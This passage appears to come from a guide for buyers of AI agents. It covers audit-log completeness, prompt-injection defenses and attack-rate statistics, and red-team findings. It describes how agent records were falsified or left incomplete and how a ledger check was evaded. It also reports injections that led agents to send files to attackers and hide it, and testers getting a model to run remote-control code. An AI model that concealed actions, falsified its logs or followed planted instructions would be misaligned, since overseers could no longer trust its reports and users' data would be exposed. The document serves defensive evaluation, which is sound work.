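Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records, but it also flagged many unaltered ones. Claude's verdicts are more useful, but if one record in 20 were false, only about a third of the records it flagged would actually be false.

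Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more honest records (11 of 14) than incomplete ones (8 of 14). Both models did much better with the invented statement about the tests, which Claude caught in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that statement as the agent's report every time.

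Each model also described too many of its citations as corroborated, meaning that they rested on something other than the agent's own words. The share it described this way was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the researchers' rules supported.

### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a party or system outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the agent's actions. Every harness must call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues built a second writer that records both. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, while separate software logged each process that started and each file that changed.

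They then compared this ledger with the harness's record. Items that appear only in the ledger were omitted from the record, and items that appear only in the record were invented or rewritten. Some frameworks legitimately write text that never passes through the model, so the comparison needs a short list of exemptions.

| Test | False or altered records detected | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
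|---|---|---|
| aider made to write false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek runs on five frameworks, with some exemptions added after the researchers had read the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 (37 without the later exemptions) |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three frameworks, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more frameworks under the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

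The GPT-5.5 result is the most convincing, because the researchers couldn't have fitted the rules to records that didn't exist yet. The comparison also found some of SWE-agent's missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. These weren't false alarms, because the calls really were missing.

An attacker who knows the rules may do better. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert a fabrication into each of 50 records. It succeeded 35 times by reusing a genuine sentence from the same record, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained that sentence. After a one-line fix that let each ledger item match only once, the model failed all 50 attempts in a second round. The stricter check also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one framework.

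The ledger has blind spots:

- **Prompts.** The comparison ignores text that the harness writes into prompts, because no second source exists for it.
- **The last tool output of a run.** The harness never sends it back to the model, so the ledger holds only the exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded.
- **Lies told to the model too.** When a harness changed a failed test to a passed one before the model saw it, the log of model traffic contained the same lie. The exit code exposed it in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, but an exit code can't reveal a false detail in an otherwise successful output.
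- **The ledger's operator.** Whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. The model provider's stored copies matched it for all 708 calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, so they can serve as a check if the provider keeps them.

One team ran all of these tests, using coding tasks of at most seven minutes. Customers of a hosted agent usually can't install such a ledger, because the vendor controls both the harness and its connection to the model. Their second record has to come from the services the agent acts on, such as a mail gateway, a file service or a bank. Zhao proposes that each deployment name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records.

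### Missing entries in Microsoft's audit logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's files. Microsoft states in its documentation that the audit records include references to the files Copilot accessed. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that some records lacked these references. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could ask Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, and the log would contain no reference to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read documents this way without the log recording it. Korman discovered the gap while trying to generate ordinary log entries, so other users may have caused it by accident.

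By design, the audit log lists Copilot's reads as Copilot interactions, not as ordinary file access by the user. So when the Copilot entry was incomplete, customers had no second entry to compare it with.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on August 17. It did not assign a CVE, the public identifier for a known software flaw, and said it had no plans to notify customers. In a reply that Pistachio quotes, Microsoft explained that it assigns CVEs when customers need to take action, whereas this fix would reach them automatically. But no update can restore entries missing from old logs, and a company that relies on those logs in an investigation or lawsuit needs to know they may be incomplete. Pistachio adds that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

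Microsoft did publish a CVE for another Copilot flaw that required no customer action, in its 2026 notice *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. That flaw let an outsider obtain data, so Microsoft may have considered it more serious. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) reports no direct harm from the logging gap, but missing entries would also make any harm harder to find. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a similar request made after the fix, and this time the log included the files.

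Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) documents another failure, in Microsoft's tool for building agents. Researchers carried out actions that Microsoft lists as logged, waited 24 hours and searched for the entries. They found none for sharing an agent, publishing it, changing its authentication or changing its conversation-logging settings. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users, turned off conversation logging and extracted its data without leaving a record of the changes or the conversation.

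All four kinds were being logged when Datadog retested in October 2025. By mid-November, two were missing again, and they were still unreliable when Datadog published its account in March 2026. Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem.

Agent logs outside Microsoft have had gaps too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports on two proprietary agent systems that IBM researchers tested in 2025. The systems did not always log the agents' internal activity, such as the actions they chose and the results they observed.

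### What vendors should disclose

Many buyers overestimate what they can trace. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (reported in Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*).

| What the vendor should disclose | Example of a checkable answer |
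|---|---|
| Events recorded | "Every tool call, including refused, failed and cancelled ones, and every change to permissions or logging settings" |
| Fields recorded | "Time, user, agent version, tool, grant, and the recipient, file, amount or attachment hash" |
| Who writes each record | "Our harness writes the session log. Your mail service writes the delivery log" |
| Who can alter or delete it | "Our infrastructure team. We send your auditor a checkpoint every hour" |
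| Retention | "One year for the list of actions, 30 days for message text" |
| Export | "Every hour, to storage that you control, at no extra charge" |
| Known gaps | "Entries from July 1 to August 17 may lack file names. We don't record what outside tool servers do with a request" |

A log entry that reads only "sent an email" won't help an auditor who needs to know where the email went. Zhao points out that the minimum audit fields in the IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues include the requested action but not the arguments that set its effect, such as the recipient. Tools from other companies need separate treatment because, as Duraphe notes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, the Model Context Protocol has no built-in standard for tracing or logging.

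Microsoft publishes much of this for Copilot. Its documentation lists log fields for each resource Copilot accessed, the kind of access, whether it succeeded, and the versions of the agent and model. Microsoft also discloses that it charges extra for logs of non-Microsoft AI applications and keeps them for 180 days. Buyers still need to test the logs because, as the Copilot failure shows, a system may not record everything its documentation lists.

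Access to a log can depend on the customer's license and settings. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) warns that some of Microsoft's agent monitoring may require an additional license. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) explains that a prompt field may be blank because the text never reached Microsoft's compliance system, or because it is there but the viewer lacks permission to see it.

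### A two-way reconciliation test

To test completeness and occurrence together, a buyer can compare the agent's log with a second writer's log for the same period:

1. Choose a class of actions, such as external emails, and get each log directly from the system that wrote it.
2. Match the entries by identifier, using each entry only once. Then compare the recipients, attachment hashes and times.
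3. List the entries left over in each log and look for an explanation for each one.

Suppose the agent's log for one week contains 40 external emails and the gateway's log contains 41.

| Result | Emails | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| In both logs, with the same details | 37 | The entries are accurate |
| In both logs, with different recipients | 1 | A false or altered entry, or a mail rule that redirected the email |
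| Only in the agent's log | 2 | Emails that failed or are still waiting, or invented entries |
| Only in the gateway's log | 3 | Missing entries, or another sender using the same account |

The totals differ by only one, but six emails need an explanation. If the gateway's records show that the agent sent even one of the last three, the claim "we log every external email" is false. A perfect match would support that claim only if all the agent's email has to pass through the gateway.

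The buyer can also run a controlled version of the comparison in a test account, using a written list of dummy actions as the second record. The list should include situations that have caused gaps before, such as summarizing a file without linking to it, making several tool calls at once and changing the logging settings. It should also include rejected actions, cancelled runs and actions by sub-agents. Before relying on the comparison, the buyer should delete one entry from a copy of the agent's log and check that the comparison flags the missing action. The Copilot Studio regression is a good reason to repeat the whole test after updates.

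### Privacy and cost

More detailed logs also create privacy and security risks. Agents read mailboxes, contracts and personnel files, so a complete log of model traffic contains a second copy of everything they read. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that putting such text in a general audit log would violate employees' privacy. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could also steal company secrets from the log. Microsoft's Copilot audit log contains identifiers for prompts and responses instead of their text, which is a sensible compromise for a log that many administrators can open.

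A detailed log can also be a disadvantage in a lawsuit. Office 365 IT Pros relays a concern from the law firm Redgrave that records of the files Copilot opened could lead the opposing party to demand those files, even if Copilot consulted them only briefly.

Storage is a smaller obstacle, at least for text. In *Hearsay*, the ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. In practice it took up 2.78 times as much, because two frameworks rewrite their whole record at every step and the researchers kept every version.

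An auditor can check most claims about permissions, including the one based on P-7, without the full text. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule requires, with limits on access and retention. Hashing a field can protect a long document, but not a short value such as an email address, because anyone can hash a list of likely values and look for a match.

After a prompt injection, investigators need the text the agent read to find the instruction it followed. A vendor can store that text separately from the list of actions, restrict who may open it, and delete it sooner. If a customer discovers an attack after the vendor has deleted the text, the remaining log may show what the agent did but not what caused it.

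## Defenses against prompt injection and the rates that describe them

A complete log helps investigators after a prompt injection succeeds. Vendors also try to prevent injections from succeeding, and the evidence a buyer needs depends on the defense. Training and classifiers make success less likely, so claims about them are statistical. Some designs rule out certain actions as long as stated assumptions hold, so a vendor can claim that the design itself prevents those actions under those assumptions.

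### Training and classifiers

Developers train models on examples of planted instructions so that the models learn to ignore them. But a trained model still reads the attacker's text and chooses the next tool call, so training can't guarantee what it will choose.

Many products therefore add software that checks the model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "probes", which inspect web pages, emails and other tool results and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Some Anthropic products also offer an "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks tool calls it rates as dangerous.

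Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat these two layers independently. Suppose each layer misses one attack in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one attack in 100 gets past both. But an attacker who disguises a theft as routine work may get past both layers for the same reason, and then up to one attack in ten gets through. A vendor that claims its layers are independent should publish the share of attacks that succeed with each layer on alone and with both on.

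A defense layer also helps more in some settings than in others. In Anthropic's tests of the older Claude Opus 4.8, the probes cut the attack success rate from 7.03% to 2.09% when the agent was coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% when it operated a computer through the screen.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, takes the choice of actions away from any model that has read untrusted text. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. Given the earlier request to summarize a folder and email it to the lawyer, it would work like this:

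1. A "privileged" model sees the employee's request and the list of tools, but none of the files. It writes a short program that reads the folder, requests a summary, looks up the lawyer's address in the contact list and sends the email.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the files.
3. The interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model returns a summary, and the interpreter stores it as data.
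4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the files.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule might allow an email only if the address came from the employee or the contact list. If a call breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it or asks the employee.

Suppose a file contains a planted instruction to send a copy to a second address. The instruction may completely control the quarantined model's output, but the model can only return text, and the program has no step that sends a second email.

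The guarantee covers the agent's actions, not the truth of what it writes. The planted text could still lead the agent to state falsely, in its summary for the lawyer, that the client has accepted a settlement. The guarantee also assumes that the employee's own request contains no text from an attacker, that the labels and rules are right, and that the interpreter has no flaws. If the interpreter shows the employee a question about an exception, the guarantee also depends on the employee reading it. Attackers may also be able to infer some private data from indirect signals, such as how many times the program repeats a step.

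CaMeL makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a public test set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. The agent with CaMeL also needed nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors charge for. CaMeL does worst when the plan depends on what the files contain. If the employee writes "do everything on the to-do list in my inbox", the privileged model can't plan the tasks because it has no access to the list.

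*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible system. FIDES also labels data and hides untrusted text from the planning model by default, but the planner can still read it. If it does, fixed rules restrict what the agent can do next.

The vendor can check a claim about such a design by bypassing the model, as in the earlier enforcement test, and showing that the interpreter stops the attacker's action.

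### A competition with 271,588 attempts

Agents without such a design rely on the model's judgment. The best public data on them come from a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, held with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. They made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates.

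In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting emails or fixing a bug. The attacker controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, could see the conversation so far, and knew which harmful action to cause. Real attackers usually know much less. The agent had a single turn, so the attacker could not gradually persuade it over a long exchange. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and warn against reading them as the frequency of real attacks.

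The participants successfully attacked every model, 8,648 times in total, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between capability and attack success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant.

The headline rate depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Dziemian and colleagues calculate their rates by dividing successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2%, while dividing by submissions gives 12.8%.

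The definition of a successful attack matters just as much. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, almost twice its official rate. Many of those attempts were not counted because its reply did not meet the concealment requirement. Concealment makes an attack worse, but sending a buyer's files to a stranger harms the buyer even if the agent mentions it.

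The results may also reflect who took part, because a few skilled participants had a large influence on them. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among those attacked, were co-authors. The models are now old, but Gray Swan has kept the competition going. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds through August 2026.

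### The same model can have very different rates

Attack success rates vary greatly by surface. In the competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through the screen and 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. Most other models were weakest with ordinary tools, so a buyer can't use a fixed factor to convert a rate from one surface to another.

Model settings also affect attack success rates, and the same setting can have opposite effects in different tests. Anthropic's card gives results with and without "extended thinking", in which the model reasons at length before acting. For Opus 4.8 without safeguards, extended thinking raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test.

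Safeguards are part of the product, so a rate measured on the model alone may describe a configuration no customer uses. Anthropic measured its browser results in Claude Cowork, with all safeguards off and then with auto mode on. Cowork always runs with at least the probes, so a customer who leaves auto mode off still has some protection, but Anthropic did not report a rate for that configuration in this test. A company that builds its own agent on the Claude API should ask which of these protections it gets.

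### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test reuses a list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker is a tester who changes the attack based on how the system responds. Fixed tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they can make a model look much safer than it is.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that tested Opus 4.5 only on those attacks would have reported a perfect score, although participants who attacked it directly had succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

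Two studies found that attacks succeeded much more often when testers adapted them to the target. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the best new attack developed for this model worked 81% of the time. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defenses. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero.

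Vendors now often call their tests adaptive, but they use the word for several different procedures. Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5 used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practiced on the same scenarios against earlier models. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimized its attacks directly against the test cases. A buyer should ask which model the attacks were adapted to, and whether the attacker could practice with the safeguards on.

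### Why repeated attempts don't multiply neatly

If each attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, an attacker's chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Published figures don't fit this formula well.

Anthropic's card includes a newer Gray Swan benchmark, on which a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed 1 − 0.998^15 = 3.0% of the time, but the card reports 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%.

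The gap is much wider for weaker models and more attempts. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer without safeguards, worked 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 86% of the time, but the reported figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the same pattern for Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark.

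| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, no extended thinking | 17.8% | 10 | 85.9% | 46.5% (60 of 129 scenarios) |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, extended thinking | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

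The success rate of single attacks doesn't determine how often repeated attacks succeed, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Two agents might each fail against 10% of attacks. One has an independent 10% chance of failing on each attempt in every scenario, while the other always fails in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest. With ten attempts per scenario, an attacker will beat the first agent in about 65% of scenarios and the second in only 10%.

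Opus 5's computer-use result resembles the second agent's. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

Using the average rate in the formula therefore usually overstates what a persistent attacker can achieve, but it can also understate it, because attackers learn. In the competition, successes against several models accumulated faster for a while, which may be when participants discovered a technique that worked widely. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

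The average success rate also stops being useful once an attacker has found an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who puts such an attack on a popular web page can use it against everyone whose agent reads the page, so a buyer needs to know how many scenarios had at least one successful attack, as well as how many attempts succeeded.

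The number of incidents a company will have also depends on how often its agents encounter attacks, so neither figure can predict it alone. If an agent reads 10,000 pages a month and one in 1,000 contains an attack, it will encounter ten attacks a month. At a success rate of 0.2%, one would succeed about every four years, and at 3.1%, about every three months. These estimates assume ordinary attacks scattered at random, so they are of little use for predicting the success of an attacker who has targeted the company and prepared for its product.

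### What zero successes can show

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of the attacks in Anthropic's browser test succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on. The result holds only for that configuration. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when Opus 5 used extended thinking and in 15 when it did not.

When attackers succeed in none of 129 scenarios, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is the rate *r* at which this result would still happen by luck 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *r*)^129 = 0.05 gives *r* = 2.3%. The attackers might therefore be able to beat Opus 5 with auto mode in about one in 43 scenarios of this kind, even though the test recorded no successes.

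It is safer to calculate the bound from the number of scenarios than from the number of attempts. Anthropic allowed ten attempts per scenario, or 1,290 in all, and using the number of attempts would lower the bound to 0.23%. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than attempts in 1,290 separate scenarios would.

In another test commissioned by Anthropic, an outside company tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode, and none succeeded. The security researcher wunderwuzzi then built an attack specifically for Claude Code, where auto mode had just become the default, and described it in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). When asked to summarize a website, Claude Code ran the attacker's code in 60% to 80% of attempts.

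That sample was too small for the exact percentage to mean much, but even a few successes show that this configuration can fail. They don't contradict the commissioned test, because its 72 scenarios gave an upper bound of 4.1% only for attacks of the kind it included, and wunderwuzzi's was a different kind.

### Comparing developers

A buyer comparing two leading models in spring 2026 would have found that Anthropic reported an attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.8 of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them, while OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5.

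GPT-5.5's score of 0.963 can't be compared with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, because they come from different tests. The 31.5% comes from a test with ten attempts per scenario to hijack an agent in a browser, using attacks by professional testers. The 0.963 comes from OpenAI's own test, with different attacks and a different way of counting. Subtracting 0.963 from 1 to get a 3.7% attack success rate therefore doesn't justify concluding that GPT-5.5 is more than eight times as safe as Opus 4.8 without safeguards, or seven times as dangerous as Opus 4.8 with them.

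For its July card, Anthropic ran both models on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, which allows a fairer comparison. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan chose because they had worked on several models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, the model with the 31.5% rate.

The comparison still has weaknesses. Anthropic ran it and published it in a document about its own product. It tested Claude without extra safeguards and the other models through their public services, which may have included safeguards, though these should have helped its competitors. The attacks were also fixed, so the results don't show what an attacker could achieve by working on one model for a week.

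Anthropic also repeated its browser test on Opus 4.8. The rate without safeguards was still 31.5%, but with auto mode it was now 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The model was the same, so the fall from 0.5% must come from the safeguards or the way Anthropic tested them. A vendor should therefore give its safeguards a version number, as it does its models.

The newest models need the same care:

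| Model | Published result | What to be careful about |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Rates per attempt and per scenario for three surfaces, with and without safeguards; 2.0% within 15 attempts on the newer Gray Swan benchmark | The zero in the browser test requires auto mode |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported | Weaker when users paste in malicious text |
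| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection | Only the indirect figure covers text planted in what an agent reads |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October 2026) | Successful attacks by an outside security company | The company sells protection against such attacks |

The safety summary in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is true but can mislead, because it mentions only the improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model makes the claim about every test but also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow certain malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that this happens with text that users paste in themselves, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5.

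Both statements can be true because Anthropic's card for Opus 5 defines prompt injection as an instruction hidden in tool results. Pasted text arrives in the user's message, so a test based on that definition excludes it. An employee may see no difference between pasting a suspicious email into the chat for a summary and letting the agent open it. CaMeL would also have trouble with pasted text, since it treats the user's message as trusted.

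*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports scores for GPT-6 Sol that it attributes to OpenAI. They correspond to failure rates of 2.87% for indirect injection and 0.01% for direct injection. The indirect rate matters more for an agent that reads other people's documents, so a vendor that advertised only "99.99%" would be omitting the more important figure. The 2.87% can't be compared with Anthropic's rates, and it can be compared with the 3.7% for GPT-5.5 only if OpenAI used the same test for both.

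PromptArmor says the attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, succeeded against leading models from every provider. It also says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark to record a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, a perfect score for that model on another benchmark may only show that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

These results may also be out of date for a particular product. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of its system card, lists a separate part on prompt injection. OpenAI's newest model is GPT-6.2 Astra, not GPT-6 Sol. Buyers of agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft should ask for results on the model and safeguards they will use.

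### The minimum form for a published rate

The table expands the earlier list of what a buyer needs to know about a statistical claim and compares it with what Anthropic published for Opus 5 in the browser. Few vendors give this much detail, but some important facts are still missing.

| What to publish with the rate | Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Product, model, settings and date | Claude Cowork with Opus 5, with and without extended thinking, July 2026 |
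| Surface, and how the attack reaches the agent | Browser; the agent sees the attack in a screenshot or the page's text |
| Attacker's goal, and what counts as success | A program in each test environment decides; no breakdown by goal |
| Source of the attacks, and what they were adapted to | Professional testers; no statement that they practiced against auto mode |
| Number of scenarios, and attempts in each | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts in each |
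| Successes per attempt and per scenario, with a confidence interval | With extended thinking, 3.70% of attempts and 11 scenarios without safeguards, none with auto mode; no interval |
| Safeguards, and their versions | All off, or auto mode on; no version |
| Legitimate work that the safeguards blocked | No figure with the results |
| Who ran the test | Anthropic |

A vendor should run the same safeguards on harmless tasks and publish how many the agent completed, because a classifier that blocked every tool call would have an attack success rate of zero. The comparison of 77% with 84% for CaMeL is a good example.

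The breakdown by goal matters because some attacks do more harm than others. A buyer may accept a 2% chance that an attacker makes the agent mark an email as read, but not a 2% chance that an attacker makes it send out a customer list.

A vendor can publish all this without releasing the attacks. Gray Swan, for example, has published its test software but withholds most of the attack texts and offers to run the full benchmark on request.

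### A buyer's own test

A buyer can also measure a rate on its own work. It should first check the vendor's rules on security testing. It then needs a test account, dummy files with invented code words, and the logging web server described earlier. The planted instructions should ask for something harmless but easy to detect, such as loading a page on that server with a code word in the address.

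1. Write at least 60 different scenarios based on tasks the agent will really do, such as reading invoices, support requests and web pages. Vary the task, the place where the instruction appears and the action it asks for. Include a few in which the employee pastes the text into the chat.
2. Run each scenario once without the planted instruction, and record whether the agent completes the task.
3. Run each scenario ten times with the instruction, changing its wording after each failure. Use the settings that employees will have.
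4. Count a success only if the request appears in the server's log.
5. Check in the agent's log that it opened the content. If it never read the planted text, leave that scenario out of the count.
6. Report the share of scenarios with at least one success, the share of attempts that succeeded, and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

The more scenarios a test includes, the stronger the claim a good result can support. The table gives the smallest number of scenarios needed to support each claim with 95% confidence.

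| Claim about the share of scenarios an attacker can beat in ten attempts | Scenarios needed with no successes | Scenarios needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 2% | 149 | 236 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

Most buyers won't write 299 scenarios, and copying one scenario 299 times would not help, because the copies would succeed or fail together. Sixty scenarios is a reasonable compromise. The upper bound on the success rate is then 4.9% if no injection succeeds and 7.7% if one does. If one does, the buyer should look closely at that scenario before calculating anything.

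A clean result is weaker evidence of safety than these numbers suggest, because office staff are not professional attackers. The test is more useful for finding problems and comparing configurations than for certifying that an agent is safe. For example, the buyer can run the same 60 scenarios with auto mode on and off, or on two competing products, and look at the scenarios where the results differ. If the agent sends out a code word even once, the buyer should limit what the agent can reach while it reads outside content, whatever rate the vendor published.

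## Red-team findings and vulnerabilities: how much to publish and who may test

A buyer's own tests will find some of an agent's weaknesses. Professional testers and outside researchers find many more, but the vendor usually decides who sees their results.

Vendors use "security testing" for several different activities. In a penetration test, testers look for flaws in a system they have agreed on with their client. In a red-team exercise, they pursue an attacker's goal, such as stealing a customer list, by any method the rules allow. AI developers also use "red-teaming" for attempts to make a model produce harmful text, which may not involve permissions. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. A vulnerability notice is an announcement to users about a known flaw, often identified by a CVE number.

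| | Who sets the scope | Who sees the result | Do customers learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise | The vendor, usually with the testers | The vendor and the testers | Only what the vendor publishes, for example in a system card |
| Penetration test | Whoever commissions it | The client and the testers | Sometimes, through a summary under a confidentiality agreement |
| Bug bounty | The vendor, in its program rules | The vendor and the researcher | Only if one of them publishes |
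| Vulnerability notice | The vendor, or another body that issues identifiers | Everyone | Yes, if they follow such notices |

A buyer can learn little from the existence of a bounty program. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it has received, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, so even the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of flaws. Access to these programs is also changing because AI has made reports easy to write. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers share code, now runs a lower-paying public program and a higher-paying one for invited researchers, according to TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. A buyer should ask who may take part in a vendor's program and whether prompt injection qualifies for a bounty.

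### What a red-team summary should state

In the first of the two IBM penetration tests mentioned earlier, Eykholt and colleagues examined a proprietary assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, locates the fault and proposes a fix. An attacker who could only post a bug report could corrupt the proposed fix and run code on the assistant's server. From there, the attacker could reach stored copies of other projects that used the assistant.

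The second product let customers build their own agents. Its tools ran any code a user supplied, on servers with unrestricted outbound network access. The servers also kept data between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the server, the model's output warned that the code might be unsafe, but the model still wrote and ran it. A debugging screen also let users run their own tools without involving the model, so training the model better would not have fixed the problem.

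Both products isolated the agent's code poorly. The assistant's developers had also relied on three weak safeguards. They treated a user's decision to tag a bug report as consent to everything the agent then did, although an attacker could hide instructions from that user. They filtered commands by matching text, which the testers bypassed using allowed commands. They also relied on monitoring designed for ordinary applications, which did not flag the agent's actions because they came from a trusted internal service.

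Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, access limits that depend on the user and the task, checks on what the agent reads and produces, and logs of its internal activity. They also want ready-made security tools, since most developers are not experts in attacks on agents.

The table uses their account of the GitHub assistant to illustrate what a useful summary contains.

| What the summary should state | What Eykholt and colleagues report |
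|---|---|
| Tester, and any ties to the vendor | A team at IBM Research; the developer is unnamed |
| Access | Source code, an infrastructure diagram and an isolated copy of the service |
| Duration | Not stated |
| Version and date | 2025, with no version |
| Targets excluded | None stated; the other test excluded agents that users made malicious on purpose |
| Findings and their severity | Detailed findings, without severity ratings |
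| Fixes | The testers reported the flaws, but the paper does not say whether anyone fixed them |
| Retest | None reported |

Some of these gaps are reasonable in a research paper, but a buyer could not use the paper to decide whether either product is safe now. Eykholt and colleagues ask whether agent security has improved since their tests, but they answer by reviewing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as it stood in February 2026. That review can't show whether the two products they tested have improved.

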